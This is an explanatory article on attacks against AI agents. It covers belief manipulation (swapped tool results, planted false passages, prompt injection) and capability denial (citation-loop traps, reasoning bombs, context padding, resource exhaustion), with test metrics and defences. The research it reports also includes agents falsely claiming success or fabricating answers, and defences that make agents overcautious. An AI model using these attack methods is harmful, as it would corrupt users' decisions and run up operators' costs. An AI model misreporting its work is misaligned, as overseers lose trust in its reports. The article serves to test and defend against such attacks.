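# Belief Manipulation and Capability Denial as Attack Goals against AI Agents

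## What the two attack goals are

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps by calling tools. The model takes in and produces only text, so software around it turns some of its output into actions, such as a web search, a database query or an email, and feeds the results back for the next step. Organisations use agents to write software, browse the web and analyse their own records. In all of this work, the agent depends on material that other people wrote or could have altered.

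That dependence gives an attacker two different goals. Capability denial stops the agent from finishing its task, or makes finishing too slow or costly. Belief manipulation leaves the agent working but makes it treat something false as true.

Suppose a retail company asks an agent which of its stores had the highest revenue. The sales records show that it was Store B, with $450,000. In one case, the database query never finishes and the company gets no answer. In a second case, the query finishes normally but attributes the $450,000 to Store A, and the agent passes that on. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) opens with this swapped label and builds a benchmark of similar errors. In a third case, someone has hidden a sentence in the records that orders the agent to drop the question and do something else, and the agent obeys.

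The stalled query is an example of capability denial, and the swapped label is an example of belief manipulation. The hidden order is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in content that an agent reads and the agent obeys them. Prompt injection is a method that an attacker can use to pursue either goal.

### The agent loop

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance, to choose and call a function) and puts the result into the next prompt. For the store question, the model might request a list of tables, read it, write a query, read the result and then answer. Everything it reads is added to its context, the text the model receives as input when it produces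 the next step.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI agent into a few parts. The language model plans and chooses actions. Memory stores knowledge and a record of past actions, in some agents across sessions. Retrieval tools collect information, such as by searching the web or reading a file, and execution tools change something, such as by sending an email or running a command. The agent operates in an environment, which for a web agent includes pages that anyone could have written.

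*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, describes an AI agent's cycle using a model from air combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, divided a fighter pilot's decisions into four steps: observe, orient, decide, and act. An agent repeats these steps, and an attacker can target each one.

When the agent observes, it takes in a tool result or a document without authenticating it. The swapped label and the hidden order both enter at this stage. When the agent orients, it interprets what it took in using its training and the existing context. An attacker may have tampered with the training data months before, or may supply misleading context now. For example, an outdated data dictionary that gives the revenue column the wrong meaning would lead the agent to misread an accurate table. An attacker who can tamper with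 the model's later training can corrupt the decision step, for example by making the model prefer a malicious source. Finally, the agent acts, making each tool call without checking the earlier stages. The result becomes the next observation, so a falsehood the agent accepts on one pass becomes part of its input on the next.

For Boyd's pilots, getting inside an adversary's loop meant deciding faster than the adversary. Raghavan and Schneier point out that an attacker can supply an AI agent's observations directly, in which case deciding quickly doesn't protect the agent. They also argue that stopping models from hallucinating (making things up) would therefore not be enough. An agent that reads a false table accurately and reasons from it correctly will still name the wrong store.

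### Integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally sorts harms by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data, integrity means that the data is correct and has not been tampered with, and availability means that the service works when users need it.

Kim and colleagues define availability for agents as protection against denial-of-service attacks and resource abuse, including attacks that run up the bill for the model's processing. Capability denial fits this definition. They define integrity as the trustworthiness of both data and control. Data includes tool results, memory and the environment, while control is trustworthy if malicious instructions do not push the agent into unintended actions. Belief manipulation attacks the integrity of data. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to email out the customer list has suffered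 a failure of control integrity, but it need not hold any false belief about the customers.

NIST calls the two violations "availability breakdown" and "integrity violation" in the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy, which is still current. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's objectives. The taxonomy also includes privacy compromise and, for generative systems, "misuse enablement", where the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the system.

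An attack that causes wrong answers can serve either goal. NIST counts an attack that makes a model worse at everything as an availability attack, even though the model keeps producing answers. In one of its examples, an early attack on spam filters, the attackers sent spam stuffed with words that are common in legitimate mail. Filters that trained on it began to block real messages, until they were not worth using. An agent that named the wrong store every time would also stop being worth using. Belief manipulation works only while the agent is right often enough for people to keep relying on it.

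An attacker can also use the same access for either goal. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on systems that fetch documents and place them in a model's input. Most of those that plant documents in the collection aim to make the system repeat content the attacker chose, but some aim to make it refuse legitimate questions.

An attacker could also combine the two goals. If the agent can answer only from an altered summary or the original sales rows, blocking access to the rows denies it one capability and leaves the false summary as its only evidence.

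### Prompt injection as a method

Simon Willison, a software developer, identified prompt injection as a class of attack in 2022. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. No mechanism marks which words the model should obey, so the model can mistake a sentence in a spreadsheet for a request from the user. The attack is usually called indirect prompt injection when the command comes from a third party through content that the agent fetches.

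NIST lists demonstrations of injected text for both goals. For availability, researchers have used injected text to instruct a model to carry out a long or looping task before answering, not to use its search tool, or to swap ordinary letters for lookalike characters, which breaks the next tool call. For integrity, they have used it to obtain false summaries, insert information of the attacker's choosing and suppress particular sources. In the store example, the hidden order could tell the agent to recompute every sale since the company's founding before it replies, or to report Store A.

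Writers differ over how broadly to define prompt injection. NIST classifies poisoning a document collection as indirect prompt injection, although a planted document can mislead without containing any command. Kim and colleagues treat injected instructions and injected false data as separate routes of attack, and Tao and Yin likewise distinguish prompt injection from their altered tool results, which never ask the agent to follow an instruction. The narrower usage is more helpful for defence, because a filter that looks for commands in incoming text might catch the hidden order but would miss the swapped label, which contains no command.

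### Why the wrong store raises no alarm

A stalled query is noticeable because the user is still waiting, a timer runs out, and the log shows a task that started but never finished.

The tool still reports success when the label is swapped, and its response has the expected format. The $450,000 is a real figure from the table, so it will pass a check that revenue is positive or within a plausible range. Tao and Yin observe that the agent would need evidence tying the amount to the right store, which here means going back to the original rows. Nothing in the response suggests that the agent should do this. Response times, error rates and the share of tasks completed, which an operator is most likely to watch, all look normal.

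Older work on machine learning shows the same asymmetry. NIST notes that attacks that degrade a whole classifier usually show up in its ordinary accuracy figures, while attacks on a few chosen cases are notoriously hard to defend against. Those findings come from attacks on training data, not from agents calling tools, but the same arithmetic applies because one wrong store among thousands of correct answers hardly changes an average.

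The standard remedies for outages don't help much either. Raghavan and Schneier recall that engineers learned to keep services available through replication and decentralisation, but argue that integrity still lacks an equivalent for AI agents. Replication keeps a service running when one machine fails. If the company runs three copies of its agent and all three read the same altered result, it gets Store A three times, and the matching answers may well reassure it.

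### What "belief" means for a language model

An agent's belief here means what it treats as true when it answers or acts, whether or not it is conscious. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing its aims and its models of the world, which are the counterparts of human desires and beliefs. Whether such a system has a mind is controversial, and Chalmers proposes a generalised notion of these states that does not depend on settling this. On this view, even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as being 60 degrees. Chalmers also uses "quasi-belief" for a belief-like state attributed to a system on the basis of its behaviour and, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes, leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs.

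For security, it is enough that attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three tasks: judging whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions or bets.

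Their model assumes that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case, and they read z as the degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j they used

logit Pr(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The constants αⱼ and βⱼ describe how the model handles that type of question, and only z changes from case to case. If a language model had no stable view of a case, no single z could account for its answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict others they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time and explained some 60 to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results come from questions with two possible answers, put to models that nobody was attacking. They support the vocabulary but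 don't show how firmly an agent under attack holds any particular belief.

A follow-up question may help distinguish a false belief from a dictated answer. Suppose an agent names Store A as the best-selling store, and someone then asks it where to send extra stock for the best-selling store. If the agent believes the swapped label, it should choose Store A, but if it was only following a hidden instruction to name Store A, it may still choose Store B.

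A belief can also be held in more than one place. Chalmers distinguishes stored attitudes, which a neural network would hold in its weights (the numbers fixed by training), from active ones, which exist in the network's activity at a given moment. Active beliefs change easily. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that changing a model's context readily modifies its beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs change as a model reasons. The swapped label changes an active belief, so it affects what one running copy of the model treats as true but not the weights. An agent with long-term memory can also store beliefs outside the model.

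### What survives a restart

If the query has hung, the operator can restart the agent. The agent will then work as it did before, provided whatever blocked the query is gone. An attacker who maintains the blockage can cause another outage, but the operator will see that one too.

A restart also empties the context, including the swapped label, but the false belief can come back from outside the context. If a tool is still altering its results, it will give the new session the same wrong store. If the agent saved "Store A had the highest revenue" to long-term memory, the next session can read the note as its own earlier finding, with no trace of the tool response behind it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document from a routine web search that corrupts an agent's memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later,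 with nothing unusual to detect at either point. Chu cites no specific incident for this, so it is a possible mechanism rather than a measured result.

Wiping the memory as well would remove the note, but also everything true that the agent had learned. Raghavan and Schneier describe the same problem with an agent's running state: clearing it loses all the context, keeping it preserves the contamination, and summarizing the conversation carries over the injected material. By then, a report or a bonus payment may also have been based on the wrong store, and restarting the agent would not correct either.

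## Testing for false beliefs and lost capability separately

Testing an agent against both attack goals requires separate measurements of false answers and lost work. In the store example, uptime and completion rates reveal the stalled query but not the swapped label.

### Why completion rates miss false beliefs

Agents often report success when they have failed, even when nobody is attacking them. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on computer-aided design tasks. Agents that worked in a single pass claimed to be done on 153 of 156 attempts, so a dashboard that counted those claims would have shown 98% completion, but only 64% of the claims were right.

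*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps whose database records what an agent changed. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 76% of failures came with a claim of success. Having a second language model judge the result from the transcript does not reliably catch these false claims, because judges treat a long, complex series of actions as evidence of success. Apparent success was also misleading under attack in *ProbeID* (2026), where task success stayed at 100% while substituted tools gave agents wrong values.

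A plain accuracy score counts wrong answers and missing answers as the same failure. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, separated the two. They made tools fail in nine ways while agents worked on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. They graded each final answer as correct, fabricated (it asserted a wrong or unsupported value) or an honest failure (it reported that the data was unavailable, or gave no result). DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often, in 68% and 63% of runs, but Haiku fabricated an answer in 19% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%.

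How the agents failed depended heavily on what the tool returned. When the system refused access, 78% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15% in a fabricated answer. When the tool returned part of the data without an error, 38% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the correct figure was $48,750. An attacker who can only block part of a data source may therefore create a false belief without adding any false data.

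The same difference can be missed in stronger models if only accuracy is measured. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave six models 41 finance questions, first with only the relevant documents and then with those documents buried in a larger folder. Burying them lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 by about 12 points and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max by 13. All of Qwen's loss came from wrong answers it gave voluntarily. Fable 5 voluntarily gave fewer wrong answers than before, but in 55% of cases it used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had. Sánchez found that several of the study's conclusions were sensitive to the automatic grader, so the contrast is more informative than the exact percentages.

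### Drift rate

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, an April 2026 paper, use separate measures for the two kinds of failure. For false beliefs they use the drift rate, which is the share of an agent's verdicts that are wrong:

drift rate = wrong verdicts / (right verdicts + wrong verdicts)

If the agent abstains, meaning that it declines to give a verdict, the question does not count in either part of the fraction.

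Suppose an agent under attack receives 100 questions. It declines 20, answers 56 correctly and answers 24 wrongly. Its drift rate is 24/80, or 30%. It responds to every question, so the service log shows no outage.

Drift rate can mislead when reported alone. An agent that declined 95 questions and answered the other five correctly would have a drift rate of zero, although abstaining so often is also a problem. Evaluations should therefore report the share of questions answered alongside drift rate. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports both. At a 25% fault rate, its guarded agent answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong.

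In Kaynar and colleagues' results, the rate of fabricated answers depends heavily on whether it is measured over all runs or only over the answers given (the drift rate). With partial data, 38% of all runs ended in a fabricated answer, and the drift rate was 49%. With access refused, only 15% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, but the agents answered so rarely that the drift rate was 70%. By drift rate alone, refusing access looks like the better way to plant a falsehood, even though it led to fabricated answers in fewer runs. An operator who wants to know how many false answers will reach users needs the share of all runs, while a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the drift rate.

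Drift rate also includes mistakes that the agent would have made anyway, so a test needs a clean run for comparison. Drift rate counts every wrong answer, whether or not it is the one the attacker wanted. This distinction doesn't matter for a true-or-false claim, which has only one wrong answer, but in the store question an agent might name Store C when the attacker wanted Store A. That answer would raise the drift rate but not the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result.

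Scoring answers only as right or wrong can miss smaller changes. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) also measured how far each answer moved towards the attacker's position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed that position outright, but 8 of its 264 answers moved substantially towards it.

A test should score an agent's decisions as well as what it says it believes. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) planted made-up concepts in the material that models used to rank options. Most models recognised the concepts as fake when asked, but the concepts still influenced their rankings.

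### Trap entry rate and wasted steps

Standard tests for lost capability are scarce. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, audited six public benchmarks of attacks on language models and found that none covered service disruption. They argue that a benchmark for service disruption should record the text generated, the time taken and the cost of each request, as well as whether the answer was correct.

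Zhan and colleagues tested one form of lost capability using academic citations. They created fake papers that cite one another in a circle, so that an agent following the references returns to where it started. They use two measures:

- The trap entry rate is the share of runs in which the agent opens at least one fake paper.
- The wasted step budget is the number of steps the agent spends on fake papers divided by the number it spends on all papers, real and fake. Despite the name, the divisor is not the agent's full allowance of tool calls.

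In one run, Qwen2.5-72B was asked for the most influential papers on Adam, a common method for training neural networks. The model opened a fake survey and followed its references to other fake papers. Three of its four steps were in the trap, so 75% of its steps were wasted.

The model then recommended the fake survey with high confidence. The trap had both wasted its time and given it a false belief, so the two kinds of failure overlap more in practice than in their definitions. A breakdown of 2,308 runs also shows this overlap. In 42% the agent never entered the trap, in 27% it accepted a fake paper without going round the loop, and in 31% it went round once. The agent revisited the fake papers repeatedly in only 0.9% of runs, within a limit of ten tool calls, although the paper describes these traps as causing infinite loops. A capability test should therefore also record whether the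 agent finished the task, since an agent that enters a trap may still finish.

### How the experiment worked

Zhan and colleagues built Potemkin, a testing proxy that intercepts the responses to an agent's ordinary tool calls, alters them and passes them on to the agent. The simulated attacker cannot see the agent's instructions or change the model. The proxy uses saved copies of search results and papers, so changes on the live web do not affect the comparison. Gemini 2.5 models wrote all the false material, so no agent under test read false text from its own model family.

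For the false-belief test, agents judged 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that fact-checkers have examined. Each search returned ten passages, of which one, three or five were false. The false passages were written as formal prose full of citations, neutral news-agency prose, or hedged rumour.

For the trap test, agents reviewed literature using 9,878 real papers from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers and their citations. The researchers inserted loops that were two, three or five steps long. Some of the fake papers were convincing, and others had invented venues and obvious oddities.

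The study includes over 11,000 runs across both tests and their clean baselines. The main experiments used five older models. Without any false passages, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. One false passage in ten raised this to 40.2%, three to 55.8%, and five to 57.9%. An attacker therefore does not need to control most of what an agent reads. Neutral news prose was the most effective style, with a drift rate of 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for formal prose and 36.9% for rumour. A filter for exaggerated or suspicious wording would therefore miss the most effective style.

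In the trap test, agents entered the trap in 55% of runs with the most convincing fake papers and 26% of runs with the most obvious ones. Once inside, every model except Llama-3 spent about 43% to 73% of its steps on fake papers. The length of the loop made little difference.

The researchers then repeated the main tests on five newer models, with up to 100 valid runs per model in each test. The table shows trap entry rates, and drift rates when five of ten passages were false.

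| Model | Drift rate | Trap entry rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Older models** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| **Newer models** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

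Newer models resisted false passages better than older ones. Mean drift fell from 58.4% in the older group to 42.5% in the newer group, and it fell in all four model families that appear in both. Even the best newer model gave a wrong verdict about a quarter of the time.

On average, the newer models entered traps as often as the older ones, about 73% of the time, excluding Llama-3, an older model that barely used its tools. But the change differed by model family. The rate fell from 95% to 51% between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and rose from 25% to 58% between the two Claude models.

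### Why an agent that avoids its tools is untested

Llama-3's trap entry rate of 5.6%, the lowest in the table, doesn't show how it would behave if it did the task. The task required the agent to retrieve papers and follow their references. Llama-3 did both in only 8 of its 450 runs, so it had few chances to open a fake paper. It entered the trap in 7 of those 8 runs.

Zhan and colleagues therefore count a run in the trap test as engaged only if the agent retrieves at least one paper and follows at least one reference. They count a run in the false-belief test as engaged only if the agent makes at least one search. They recommend reporting the share of engaged runs and treating an agent that rarely engages as untested rather than robust.

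This condition also affects the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It engaged in about a quarter of its runs, and its entry rate in those runs was 51%, twice the headline figure. Some of the apparent decline between the two Claude models may be due to the newer one using its tools more, but this can't be determined from the comparison because the paper gives no engagement rates for the newer models.

The engaged-only rate is also biased. Opening a single fake paper counts as entry, even if the agent follows no references. Engaged runs go furthest into the citations, so they have the most chances to encounter a fake. Reporting both rates is safer.

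In a further test on Llama-3, adding Reflexion, a method in which a model reviews its earlier attempts, raised the share of engaged runs to 11% and the raw entry rate from about 4% to 10%. Reflexion made the agent do more of its job, but the raw rate misleadingly makes this look like a loss of security.

An agent can also go untested because the attack never reaches it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) reports that 39 of the 43 attacks in a prompt injection benchmark were never delivered. The software inserted an attack only if a description field matched one of four exact phrases, and otherwise ran the task without it. The benchmark still counted all 43 as attack trials.

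The same benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. After Shaw fixed these and other faults, the attack success rate against one model fell from a reported 62.8% to zero. The model had read the planted text in 41 of the 43 cases and never followed it. Faulty test software can therefore make an agent look much weaker than it is, as well as stronger.

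Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *GreyZone*, a benchmark for automated attack-testing services, that a timeout or a failed delivery does not show that an agent resisted. Such a run has no verdict to score in a false-belief test, but in a denial test a timeout may be the result the attacker wanted.

### Does resisting one attack worsen the other?

Zhan and colleagues argue that the two weaknesses are distinct, and that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. The first claim has better evidence than the second.

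To test whether the weaknesses are distinct, researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict which false-passage attacks would succeed, using features such as wording, and then used it to predict which traps would succeed. They also did the reverse, training on traps and testing on false passages. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores were 0.55 and 0.58. An attacker who knows what makes a false passage persuasive therefore knows little about what makes a trap work, which fits the idea that false passages exploit how an agent weighs evidence and traps exploit how it follows links.

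In the table, models with lower drift also tend to have lower trap entry, so that result does not show that resisting one attack makes an agent more vulnerable to the other. The rank correlation between drift and trap entry, which runs from −1 for exactly reversed orderings to +1 for identical ones, is +0.5 for the five newer models and +0.8 for the four older ones that used their tools. Including Llama-3 also gives +0.8.

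The paper's own figures don't support a trade-off between models, but these samples are too small to establish the opposite, that the two kinds of resistance go together. Random orderings would match at least this well more than one time in five for the newer models, and one time in six for the four older ones.

Testing separately for false beliefs and lost capability is still good advice, because a good result on one type of attack is weak evidence about another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate of all ten models but still entered 58% of traps. *ANGLER* (2026) found a similar gap between types of attack in more recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with hostile content planted in web pages at most 5.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%, but direct prompt injection succeeded against both about a third of the time.

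### Making true claims look doubtful

An attacker might also want an agent to reject something true. Zhan and colleagues tested whether wording alone could cause this by writing pairs of claims that differed only in how confident they sounded, for example "results suggest" versus "results prove". Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims in hedged wording and 6.8% in confident wording. Hedging made little difference to false claims, with agents getting 43.1% of the hedged ones and 45.7% of the confident ones wrong.

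If this effect is real, an attacker could weaken an agent's belief in a true statement by making it sound more cautious, without adding any false information. Agents would also be less likely to believe careful scientific writing. But the percentages come from only 10 errors in 69 judgments of the cautious versions, compared with 5 in 73 for the confident ones. The increase came entirely from Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, with three extra errors each. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference, and Qwen2.5 made slightly more errors on the confident versions. This is a reason to include reworded true claims in a test, but it is not yet a reliable finding about agents in general.

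### Two simple defences

Zhan and colleagues also ran an exploratory test of two defences. Perplexity filtering removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. Their version of spotlighting instructs the agent to examine tool results critically. They measured how often each attack succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Defence | False-belief attack success | Trap success | Clean tasks completed |
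|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
| Perplexity filtering | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Spotlighting | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

The defences stopped the traps completely but only reduced false beliefs. The researchers think this is because an agent moving through a loop leaves a recognisable pattern, whereas a false passage resembles the normal variation in how sources are written.

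All three settings also made the agents overcautious. They rejected legitimate tool results, which reduced task completion by 25 to 35 percentage points. An operator who deployed one of these defences to prevent denial attacks would therefore cause a permanent, partial denial of capability. The zero in the trap column also calls for some caution, as Llama-3's low score does, because an agent that rejects more tool results has fewer chances to enter a trap. Loosening the perplexity filter raised clean-task completion from 48% to 58%, so better tuning might recover some of the loss.

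### How far the results apply

The study tested the trap only with academic citations. Other tools could trap an agent in similar ways, for example through web links or records that refer to one another. Agents also had only ten tool calls per task. With hundreds, an agent might have more chances to notice the loop, or might waste far more effort in it.

The threat model also assumes that the agent cannot reach any independent source. This fairly tests what happens when an attacker controls the tool, but many real agents could check other sources. Newer versions have also replaced all ten models. The study's percentages are therefore not estimates of how a current agent would perform. The study is now most useful for its methods and for showing that an agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

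### A short test procedure

1. **Choose tasks with known answers.** Include a decision that depends on each answer, such as where to send extra stock. Save the source material so that every run uses the same version.
2. **Run the tasks without an attack.** This gives the normal error rate, completion rate, time and cost. Repeat each task, because an agent's answers can vary. *Lazy Grounding* (2026), a study of search agents, ran each question three times with clean material and three times with misleading documents added.
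3. **Run the two attacks separately.** For a false belief, change one fact, such as the store label, and leave the tool working. For lost capability, delay or block the same query without changing any facts. Then try returning only some of the rows, since missing data can cause either kind of failure.
4. **Check that the agent met the attack.** Use the tool log to confirm that the altered result was in the agent's input, or that the blocked call took place. If not, mark the run as untested. Even a carefully built test needs this check: in the study by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault in 118 of 2,100 runs.
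5. **Grade each run against the known answer.** Record it as correct, wrong, declined or unfinished, and check the follow-up decision too. Kaynar and colleagues found that two AI judges agreed on 94% of runs when they compared the answer with the truth, but on only 67% when they had to classify the agent's behaviour.
6. **Report the two results separately.** For false beliefs, give the drift rate, the share of questions answered and the normal error rate. For lost capability, give the share of tasks finished and the extra time, steps and cost. Include the number of runs behind each percentage, and the number marked untested.
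7. **Repeat everything with the defences on.** Include the clean tasks, so that a defence which works by stopping the agent from doing its job shows up as a loss.

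## Keeping an agent running under denial attacks

An attacker can stop or slow an agent by making the model reason for far too long, by multiplying its tool calls, by filling its context with material the operator pays for again at every step, or by using up memory, disk space or quotas. These methods don't require false statements, and in several of the experiments below the agent still reached the right answer.

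### Very long reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they write more when a problem looks harder. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The cost of a request is roughly proportional to its total input, reasoning and answer tokens, so even a short input is expensive to process if it triggers very long reasoning.

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that have this effect. They tested the puzzles on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The most effective set drew an average of 18,759 tokens per response, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions and 11,926 for math competition problems. In a test on Qwen3-32B, filters that examined both the puzzles and the start of each response caught only 1.6% of the puzzles.

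The attacker in this study is a customer of the model, so the attack harms the provider and the other customers who share its servers. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles requests in order of arrival. When 10% of the requests were malicious, they took 64.3% of the computing time and halved the number of legitimate requests served per minute. But the legitimate requests were all short factual questions. If they had been as long as the competition problems, the average token counts suggest the attacker's share would have been about 15%.

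*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) aims the same kind of attack at agents. A short piece of text, placed in an instruction or in something the agent reads, leads the agent to open an attacker-controlled web page. The page contains a demanding problem that appears relevant to the task and guidance that encourages elaborate reasoning. Because the page stays in the agent's context, the effect continues in later steps.

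A shopping agent running on Llama-3.1-70B normally took 30 seconds per task. Under attack, it took 325 seconds and wrote 9.7 times as much reasoning. Its accuracy went from 95% to 96%, which is well within sampling error for 50 tasks. Agents that handled email or ran operating-system commands slowed by a similar factor, as did agents running on GPT-OSS-120B.

A slowdown attack is the opposite of belief manipulation. The agent's answers are as good as before, but they arrive too late for a user who needed one within a minute. The attack would not change the drift rate, and it would change the completion rate only if the test had a deadline. Without a deadline, it would show up only in the time and cost figures.

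The attack worked much better with full access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues estimate that it worked from start to finish in 87% of attempts on the Llama shopping agent, but in only 30 to 48% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they could reach only through its public interface. They tuned each attack to a specific task, and when they reused one on other shopping tasks, the success rate on Llama fell to 31%. All of the models are now old, so these results show that the attack can work but not how great the risk is today.

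### Extra tool calls

A tool can prolong a task by returning results in small pieces, each with a suggestion to call again. It can also return errors that lead the agent to retry, change the call's parameters and replan without making progress. The looping citation trails described earlier waste steps in a similar way.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tested an attack that uses chains of tool calls on six models and found that it greatly increased resource use while most tasks still succeeded. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Billable State* that output peaked at 658 times the normal amount. Limiting the length of each response does not prevent this, because every response can be short.

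### Paying again for the same context

At each step, the software around the model usually sends it the earlier tool results again, and the provider charges for them again. Zhang and colleagues express the total input over N model calls as

total input = N × P + [N(N − 1) / 2] × T

where P is the size of the starting prompt and T is the size of each tool result. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 500 tokens, ten calls use 32,500 input tokens and twenty calls use 115,000. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the input by about 3.5. This happens in honest work too, but an attacker who controls a tool's results can increase both T and N.

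In a small test, the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to only the first result. Each later call still carried about 400 extra tokens. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens over three calls. The agent completed its task every time.

The main experiment covered 243 sessions across six model families. In the worst session, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first call's input. That ratio overstates the increase in cost, because the first call can be tiny. Among the 69 attack sessions with a listed price, the most expensive cost $3.40, while no honest session cost more than 2.5 cents. For a company that runs thousands of sessions a day, this price difference matters more than the input ratio.

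### Memory, disk space and quotas

An attacker can also fill up the machine that runs the agent. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai et al., USENIX Security 2026) examined how 20 popular open-source agents store data. Agents release some data after a single exchange, keep some until the session ends, and never release the rest. An attacker has to fill the machine with the first kind in one request, but can build up the second over a conversation and the third over many sessions.

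The researchers built AgentDoS, a fuzzer (a program that tries many inputs to find one that breaks the software). It first analyses the agent's code to find which operations store data and when the agent releases that data. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests that should reach those operations and revises them according to how much memory or disk space they use. AgentDoS reports a flaw if the agent stops responding.

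It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents, while an earlier fuzzer found only three of them. Fifteen of the flaws have received identifiers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The test machines had only each agent's minimum hardware, so an attack might take longer to use up a production server's capacity.

One of the agents limited how long each session and each download could last, but it never deleted the downloaded files. An attacker could keep opening new sessions, each within its limits, until the disk was full.

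OSV's *CVE-2026-33235* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a similar weakness in AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents. An attacker could exhaust the system's resources through a feature that fills in text templates. The flaw's severity is rated 7.7 out of 10, with a high impact on availability and none on integrity.

### Caps on steps, tokens, time and money

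The first defence is to have the surrounding software enforce limits, since the agent may not detect its own overspending. Zhang and colleagues combined limits on input size, input growth between calls, the number of tool calls and total cost. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. The growth limit usually triggered first, and it raised a false alarm in only 2 of 1,050 runs without an attack.

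The limit on consecutive tool calls was far more disruptive. At the middle setting, it cut off all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. When the researchers changed the rule to enforce the limit only if the context was also growing abnormally, it interrupted none of the 60, though the cost cap still stopped seven.

In another test, a fixed cap of 10 cents interrupted 9 of 24 honest tasks after each had completed nine of its ten milestones. A cap that rose to as much as 16 cents as the software verified progress let 22 tasks finish, compared with 13 under the fixed cap. This doesn't show that checking progress helped, because the rising cap also allowed more spending.

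Retries can defeat a spending cap if each attempt gets a new allowance. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives each part of a task a single budget that retrying or replanning cannot renew. Before each model call, a gateway sets aside the most the call could cost. A simpler cap that adds up costs after each call cannot stop the call that exceeds the limit, only the calls after it.

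Caps limit the loss but don't ensure that a task finishes. An attacker who wants a task to fail can make it run until it hits the cap, and a 60-second deadline would have turned OTora's delays into outages. Operators can tell that a cap is too tight when legitimate jobs keep stopping at the same step or cost, and too loose when the cost per finished job and the slowest completion times rise without triggering it.

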